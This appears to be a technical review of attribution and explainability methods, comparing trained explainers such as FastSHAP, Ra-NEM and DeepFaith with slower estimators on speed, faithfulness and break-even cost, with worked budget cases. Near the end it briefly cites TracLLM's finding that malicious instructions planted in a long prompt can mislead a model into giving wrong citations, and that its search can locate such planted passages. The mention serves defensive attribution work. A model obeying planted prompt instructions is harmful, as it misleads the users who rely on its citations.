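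The copying network took 35 milliseconds and lost little faithfulness on heartbeats, scoring 0.776 against the slow version's 0.828. The faithfulness score measures how well an explanation's ranking of the parts matches the effect of replacing each part with a generated one. The loss was much larger on two synthetic datasets, where it fell from 0.872 to 0.556 and from 0.921 to 0.694.

The copying network's explanations were also closer than the slow version's to the regions that cardiologists had marked (0.648 against 0.587 on a localisation score), so they were more plausible despite being less faithful.

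The FastSHAP network took only 6 milliseconds but scored 0.556 on heartbeats. On the first synthetic dataset it scored about −0.18, worse than a random ranking. The researchers had trained it on signals with pieces spliced in from other recordings but tested it with generated replacements, and they suspected this mismatch was the cause. Training it on generated replacements made no real difference. They concluded that the synthetic data contains too little stable structure for a single-pass explainer to learn.

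That conclusion is doubtful, because the copying network reached 0.556 on the same dataset. The FastSHAP network was trained on only 24 coalitions for each of 200 signals, which may have been too few. The comparison also doesn't prove that copying is the better method, because the copying network had a different architecture and was trained on 400 to 1,000 signals. It also receives a profile of how the classifier responds when parts of the signal are hidden, which takes extra passes through the classifier for every explanation and may exceed a limit of ten.

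### Results on images and text

Ra-NEM comes closest to filling the target region on photographs. The table shows averages over four classifiers, where the score is insertion area minus deletion area:

| Method | Seconds per image | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.004 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 12.835 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.013 | 0.390 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.092 | 0.374 |
| Gradient | 0.008 | 0.294 |

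Grad-CAM++ is a later version of Grad-CAM. On these averages, Ra-NEM dominates every other method in the table. It had the best score on three of the four classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. RISE did poorly on two of the newer classifiers, so part of Ra-NEM's lead comes from consistency. The scores Ra-NEM gives to pixels only rank them, so they don't measure how much the output would change without a given pixel.

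*DeepFaith* reports similar speeds, with 3.1 milliseconds per photograph and 2.1 per retinal scan, compared with 11.3 and 8.5 for a gradient. Its explainer is faster because it never runs the model it explains. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, it had the best or joint-best average rank on the ten faithfulness tests.

But on retinal scans with one of the classifiers, DeepFaith came first on only one of the ten tests, and KernelSHAP had a better deletion area (0.314 against DeepFaith's 0.356). KernelSHAP used only ten altered copies of each image, far too few to determine separate scores for 196 patches, so the study can't show how DeepFaith compares with a slow method given enough copies. The paper also prints the same detailed scores for two different image tasks, so at least one of those sets must be wrong.

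### When training pays for itself

Suppose preparing an explainer takes time T, each of its explanations then takes a, and each explanation from the alternative method takes b. After N explanations the total times are equal when T + N·a = N·b, so the break-even number is

N = T/(b − a)

The next table assumes 10 hours of preparation and uses the published times per explanation.

| Trained explainer | Alternative | Time saved per explanation | Break-even number |
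|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | RISE | 12.8 s | 2,800 |
| GRAIL-fast, copying | Slow version of GRAIL | 12.5 s | 2,900 |
| DeepFaith | Integrated gradients | 92 ms | 391,000 |
| DeepFaith | Gradient | 8.2 ms | 4.4 million |
| DeepFaith | Grad-CAM++ | 2.9 ms | 12.2 million |

The break-even number depends far more on which method the trained explainer is compared with than on how fast the explainer runs. If DeepFaith produced explanations instantly, its break-even number against integrated gradients would fall only from 391,000 to 378,000.

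Ten hours is a round figure for preparation time, which varies. Stiller and colleagues report 3 to 8 hours on a GPU for most of their simulations. Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 images for ten epochs, with six values of k per image in each epoch. That makes 600,000 masked images, or about 1.8 million forward-equivalent passes through the classifier. If RISE uses 5,000 runs per image, as in the PhaseWin comparison, it could explain only 360 images with that many passes. The 1.8 million passes don't include the work of updating Ra-NEM's own network.

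For an explainer that learns by copying other explanations, T also includes the time needed to compute them. At 12.5 seconds each, 1,000 heartbeat explanations take about 3.5 hours. The explainer therefore can't break even against the method it copied until it has produced at least as many explanations as it learned from. DeepFaith used 20,000 photographs, and running nine of its 14 source explainers on them would take over three hours at the published speeds. Scoring the results on ten faithfulness tests would take more time.

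Stiller and colleagues calculated the break-even number by counting model runs instead of hours. They gave the slower methods enough runs to reach about the same error as OperatorSHAP, and found that OperatorSHAP took fewer runs in total, including training, after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations. A rough calculation gives a similar range. With 256 coalitions for each of 4,220 training inputs, 300 rounds of training take about 324 million model runs. That many runs would produce about 316,000 KernelSHAP explanations at 1,024 runs each, or 9,900 at 32,768.

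Where integrated gradients is just as faithful, OperatorSHAP saves far less, at most about three passes per explanation. At that rate, it would take over 100 million explanations to make up for 324 million runs.

These figures measure total computing time. Someone who needs an answer within a tenth of a second can't wait 12.5 seconds for the slow version of GRAIL, even if only a few hundred people will ever ask for an explanation. Stiller and colleagues make the same argument for systems that return an explanation with every prediction.

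### Model updates and unfamiliar inputs

An explainer trained in advance saves time only if it produces enough explanations before the model changes. DeepFaith has to produce 391,000 to save time over integrated gradients, which would take 39 days at a service that explains 10,000 photographs a day. If the service updates its classifier every month and spends 10 hours preparing a new explainer each time, DeepFaith never saves it time. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model.

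An explainer that isn't retrained after the model changes can be wrong without any visible sign. DeepFaith doesn't run the model, so its explanations stay the same after an update. FastSHAP does run the model, but only to correct the total. Suppose an update makes the three-feature model ignore x₃, so that the output falls from 1.2 to 1. The right scores are now (0.5, 0.5, 0). The old explainer still produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), and FastSHAP's completeness step then subtracts a third of the 0.2 excess from each score, which gives about (0.43, 0.43, 0.13). The total is correct, but x₃ still has a positive score even though the model ignores it.

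Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem. Unlike a sampling method, which runs the model on the input it is explaining, a trained explainer relies on similar inputs it saw in training and can fail badly on a single input, as with the restaurant review described earlier. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* suggests the same reason for Ra-NEM's failures, since its network only predicts which pixels matter and sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

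Stiller and colleagues tested this by leaving one grid size out of the training data. On Burgers' equation, the explainer did just as well on the missing size. For heat on a flat surface, they left out the finest grid, which has 1,024 cells. The correlation with the reference values fell from 0.929 to 0.793, and the relative error nearly doubled, from 0.391 to 0.763.

Despite this problem, R² fell only from 1.000 to 0.998. R² is a weak test with so many cells because most of the random coalitions contain either very few cells or nearly all of them, and any explanation with the right total predicts those outputs fairly well. If half of the 1,024 cells contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, an explanation that gave every cell the same score would still have an R² above 0.999. Comparing a few of a trained explainer's explanations with those from a slow estimator is a better test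 of whether the explainer can handle a new kind of input.

### Testing an explainer on what it learned to optimise

Testing an explainer on new inputs shows whether it has memorised its training data, but not whether it has learned to exploit a flaw in the test. How much this matters depends on which explanation gets the best possible score.

With the completeness step, FastSHAP's loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to the squared distance between its estimates and the exact Shapley values. A lower loss on the same new inputs therefore means more accurate estimates, so it is reasonable to use the loss for both training and testing. This doesn't establish whether Shapley values are the right target.

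Insertion area gives no such assurance. In the three-feature example, a network that optimised it alone would learn the order x₁, x₃, x₂, which separates the two interchangeable features and has the worst deletion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* treats the two areas as a single goal only because its formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. Ra-NEM never removes the top-ranked pixels during training.

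The researchers also measured how much of an image they had to black out before the classifier changed its prediction. On ResNet50, this took 16.8% of the pixels with Ra-NEM's ranking, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM did not train on this test, so its lead is decent evidence that it learned more than how to score well on insertion. The evidence is limited, though, because the test still removes pixels, and blacked-out pixels were one of the replacements used in training.

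Two further checks are less convincing. Ra-NEM kept its lead over RISE and integrated gradients on one classifier when the researchers filled the removed pixels with noise, zeros or blur, but it had trained with all three fills. They also gave the classifier random weights and found that the explanations changed almost completely, which they take as evidence that Ra-NEM isn't just outlining the object. But random weights also scramble the classifier activations that Ra-NEM reads, so a network that used those activations only to outline objects would also pass.

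DeepFaith has a more direct overlap, since the same ten tests are used to select its training examples and to compare it with other methods. Training a network to copy a slow explainer can also favour a particular test. The slow version of GRAIL scores best on the first synthetic dataset when generated signals replace the absent parts, but with spliced replacements it scores −0.184, against 0.568 for integrated gradients. A network that copied it perfectly would get the same scores on both tests.

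A stronger evaluation would keep at least one type of replacement out of both training and the selection of examples. Planted rules like Delaunay's would be even better, because they involve no removal score. If either of two words triggers the rule, the test would reveal whether an explainer had learned to separate interchangeable features, because such an explainer would rank one of the words too low.

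## Choosing a method for a given budget

No explainer is best for every model, dataset and test, so the choice should rest on measurements of the model that needs explaining. One way to turn those measurements into a decision is:

1. Write down who will use the explanation and what they will do with it, then pick a faithfulness test that matches.
2. Set a hard cost limit and a minimum faithfulness before seeing any results.
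3. Discard methods that can't run on the model or need access the user doesn't have.
4. Measure the rest on a pilot sample of the user's own inputs.
5. Draw the frontier and choose a method on it that meets both limits.
6. Confirm the choice on fresh inputs, against random rankings.

### Limits, pilot and confirmation

Setting the limits first stops people from moving them later to admit a favourite method. The budget may need to cover memory as well as time. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, plots faithfulness against each and finds that the trade-offs differ. Its streaming version produces identical attributions with less memory but takes somewhat longer, so it makes sense only when memory is limited.

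A raw faithfulness score means little by itself. It is easier to set a minimum on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a trusted slow method gets 1:

relative faithfulness = (score − random score) / (slow method's score − random score)

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On film reviews, random rankings scored 0.707 and integrated gradients scored 0.745, the best result. Attention scored 0.735, which is 0.74 on the relative scale. The plain gradient scored 0.704, slightly worse than random. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gradient beat every other method. A pilot therefore has to use the kind of input that the user wants to explain.

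Published timings can rule out a method before the pilot only when the margin is very large. For the small image that took SHAP 27 seconds, Chuang and colleagues list 55 milliseconds for integrated gradients and 23 for Grad-CAM. If the limit is 60 milliseconds, these timings rule out SHAP, but integrated gradients might or might not meet the limit on different hardware. Chuang and colleagues advise choosing a method by how much delay the use allows, and they consider gradient methods too slow for real-time systems. That depends on the system, since 23 milliseconds could be too long for an advertising auction but acceptable for a card payment.

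*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) is a good example to follow for the pilot's timings. The researchers ran one warm-up image, made sure the GPU had finished before reading the clock, and averaged over 100 images. They used the largest batches that would fit in memory and labelled the results as throughput. If each case has a deadline, it is better to time one input at a time and report the slowest 1% as well as the average.

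The pilot also has to include enough inputs to distinguish the methods. If the difference in faithfulness between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.2 across inputs, the average difference has a standard error of 0.02 with 100 inputs and 0.01 with 400.

The last step needs fresh inputs because the best score in a pilot is partly due to chance. If 20 settings were equally good and each average score had an independent standard error of 0.02, the best would look about 0.04 better than it really was. If the chosen method fails on the fresh inputs, the next candidate needs another fresh sample, because testing one candidate after another on the same sample will eventually produce a pass by chance.

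### When no method qualifies

The remedy depends on which limit a method fails to meet. If it narrowly misses the faithfulness minimum, the user can lower that minimum and record why.

If a method needs too many model runs, the user can group features. Combining 87 features into 12 groups cuts leave-one-out from 88 runs to 13. If there isn't time to compute an explanation before the deadline, the user can compute it later if they store the input and the exact version of the model. If there are too many cases to explain, the user can explain fewer of them, or train an explainer if the number of cases exceeds the break-even number.

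Sometimes no method within the budget is faithful enough. Giving no explanation is then better than giving a convincing but wrong one. A lender that must state its reasons doesn't have this option and may need a different model.

### AutoXAI and the Explainability Solution Space

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) tried to automate parts of this choice with AutoXAI, presented in *Why Should I Choose You?*. The user picks a question, a type of explanation and weights for properties such as faithfulness. AutoXAI then selects suitable methods, tries different settings, measures the explanations on those properties and ranks the results by the weighted sum.

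In one example, a physician wants explanations from a diabetes model with ten features. The weights are 2 for faithfulness, 1 for stability under small changes and 0.5 for brevity. The top-ranked explanation is a LIME explanation that lists one feature. A five-feature version is more faithful (1.07 against 0.83 after scaling) but ranks lower, mainly because it is longer.

AutoXAI's ranking ignores how long an explanation takes, so it doesn't favor settings that need fewer model runs. The top LIME setting used 3,656 altered inputs, while exact Shapley values for the ten features would have taken only 1,024 runs with a single baseline, one for each coalition. AutoXAI does shorten its own tests by stopping early and reusing results, which cut one stability test from 488 seconds to 1.2 with a similar score.

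*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 11 text explainers for a system that matches social media posts with fact-checked claims. The tool averaged faithfulness and plausibility, and it recommended occlusion. Occlusion and the plain gradient were nearly equal on faithfulness (0.963 and 0.966), so plausibility decided the result. Someone who cared only about compute and faithfulness would choose the gradient.

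*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) relies on expert judgement instead. It rates five types of explanation from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including fidelity and efficiency (here meaning speed). It combines the ratings into scores for compliance staff, users and developers, then into one overall score.

| Input to the choice | AutoXAI | Explainability Solution Space |
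|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Measured on the user's model | Expert rating |
| Stability | Measured on the user's model | Not rated |
| Running time | Not used | Expert rating, with typical latencies from elsewhere |
| Importance of each property | Weights from the user | Weights from the framework |

Mestre and colleagues apply the framework to a bank that has 200 milliseconds to process each card payment. They recommend SHAP for every transaction, counterfactuals (small changes to the input that would have reversed the decision) for disputes, and a weekly set of extracted rules for auditors.

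This division of work is sensible, but the scores barely support it. The framework multiplies each method's overall score by its efficiency rating, which gives SHAP 15.3 and counterfactuals 11.5. If SHAP's efficiency rating were 3 instead of 4, its score would be about 11.5, almost the same as that of counterfactuals. The paper also lists SHAP's developer score as 4.7 when its formula gives 4.9, but correcting this doesn't change the ranking. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that the bank is a representative profile, not a specific deployed system, and that the framework can't treat 200 milliseconds as a strict pass-or-fail limit.

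### Fraud decisions within 200 milliseconds

This case uses the transaction volume and accuracy from that profile, but replaces its tree model with a neural network. The assumptions are:

- The network has 87 features and scores 4.2 million transactions a day.
- Other processing leaves 60 milliseconds for the explanation.
- One forward pass takes 2 milliseconds, and passes run one after another.
- The network flags about 3,900 transactions a day. This follows from a fraud rate of 0.08%, of which the system catches 83%, with 71% of its alerts correct.

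| Method | Passes | Time | Daily passes, all transactions | Daily passes, flagged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 6 ms | 12.6 million | 11,700 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 steps | 24 | 48 ms | 101 million | 93,600 |
| Leave-one-out | 88 | 176 ms | 370 million | 343,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 512 coalitions | 512 | 1,024 ms | 2.2 billion | 2.0 million |

The gradient and integrated gradients meet the time limit. Leave-one-out might too if the network can process its 88 inputs in one batch, so the pilot should include it. If one of these methods also meets the faithfulness minimum, the bank can use it.

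If none does, the bank should question whether explanations need to meet the time limit. The payment system needs a decision within 200 milliseconds, but a customer or analyst can usually wait a few seconds for the reasons. Running KernelSHAP on only the flagged transactions takes less than a sixth of the computation needed for a gradient on every transaction. The roughly 570 frauds a day that the network misses would get no explanation at first, but the bank could explain them later from stored inputs.

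The choice is easier for the tree model in the original profile because TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values for it. This typically takes under 50 milliseconds, according to Mestre and colleagues.

### An offline audit of 10,000 images

Suppose auditors want to know how often a medical image classifier relies on labels printed on the scans. The assumptions are:

- The auditors have the classifier's weights and four GPU-hours.
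- A gradient takes 3 passes and 0.008 seconds per image.
- RISE takes 5,000 passes and 12.8 seconds per image.
- RISE has proved faithful enough in a pilot.

RISE would take 36 hours to run on every image. The method in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* would need 3.4 GPU-hours at its reported rate. That fits the budget but leaves little time for checking. In the same study, a competing method called SAMP was no more faithful than the study's own method, even though SAMP averaged 2,040 steps and other methods had a fixed budget of about 200.

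A two-stage design leaves more time for checks. The auditors compute a gradient for all N images and run RISE on a random sample of m. If the two methods take c and C passes per image, then

total cost = N·c + m·C

With m = 400, the total is 10,000·3 + 400·5,000 = 2.03 million passes, compared with 50 million for running RISE on every image. The 2.03 million passes take about 87 minutes, nearly all of it on the random sample.

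Checking random images, as well as those the gradient highlights, can find cases the gradient misses. Suppose the classifier relies on labels in 500 of the 10,000 images. Most of these images show the label twice, and either copy is enough for the prediction, so the gradient at both is close to zero. The gradient highlights a label in 600 images, but only 50 of them are among the 500, so checking only highlighted images would miss the other 450.

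If the auditors check only the 600 flagged images, they will find 50 cases and conclude that the problem affects 0.5% of the images. Checking the flagged images more thoroughly won't help, because the other 450 cases are among the unflagged images. A random sample of 400 images would contain about 20 cases, 18 of them unflagged. The auditors would then estimate the rate at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

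Once they know about the labels, they can test for the problem directly by covering every label and running the classifier again. This takes 20,000 passes, including those for the original outputs, which is fewer than the gradients took.

A measure of uncertainty can miss errors in the same way. If all the trained explainers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare make the same mistake on an input, their disagreement is zero and the input isn't flagged. That approach therefore still needs a random check of the unflagged inputs.

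Measuring a random sample exactly can also improve scores that take little compute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used gradients to estimate the effects of a language model's internal components. They then measured the exact effects of a random sample, drawn equally from components with small and large estimates. They shifted every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error and used the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The shift is the same for every unmeasured component, so it corrects the size of their estimates but not their order.

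### A long prompt with API access only

In the last case, a company wants to know which passages in a long prompt led to an answer. The assumptions are:

- The prompt has 160 passages of 500 tokens each, and the question itself is short enough to ignore.
- The model is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with half-price batch processing.
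- Each run produces 300 output tokens, including reasoning.
- The company will spend up to $25 and can wait several days.

API access rules out methods that need gradients or attention. It may also rule out methods that need token probabilities, such as the one *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes for commercial APIs. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't return these probabilities. Without them, an API user can score each altered prompt by whether the model still gives the same answer.

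Asking the model to cite its sources takes only one call. But Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *TracLLM* that malicious instructions in the prompt can mislead the model into giving wrong citations. Leave-one-out can also miss a malicious instruction if a genuine passage supports the same answer.

Wang and colleagues search groups of passages instead. To find the top five of 160, a version of their method could start with ten groups of 16, estimate each group's Shapley value, keep the best five groups and split each in half. After five rounds, each remaining group is a single passage. The table assumes that discarded passages stay out of later prompts and that both Shapley methods use five random orders, per round in the case of the group search:

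| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 161 | 12.8 million | $130 | $65 |
| Shapley sampling, single passages | 797 | 31.9 million | $331 | $165 |
| Group search | 235 | 3.6 million | $40 | $20 |

Only the group search in batch mode meets the limit. The calls within a round can run as one batch, but the rounds have to run one after another.

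The company can spend the remaining $5 on checking the explanation. It asks the question again without the five chosen passages, then with only those five, and does the same for ten random sets of five passages. The 22 calls cost about $4.60 in batch mode. If removing the chosen passages changes the answer no more often than removing random ones, the company should not use the explanation.

The group search always returns five passages, even if eight mattered. Wang and colleagues score a group by averaging only the largest 20% of its gains, which helps to find repeated evidence. With five orders, that is only one gain, so one unusual answer could decide the group's score. In their tests, the full method found 89% of the malicious passages that one type of attack had planted in a question-answering dataset.

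OpenAI charges a hundredth as much for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, so the same search would cost 40 cents at the standard price. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model that explains answers without API calls. Either approach may identify passages that GPT-6 Astra didn't use. The company can check by running GPT-6 Astra without the suggested passages and then with only those passages, which costs about 40 cents in batch mode. If the suggestions fail this test, the company can still afford the full search.
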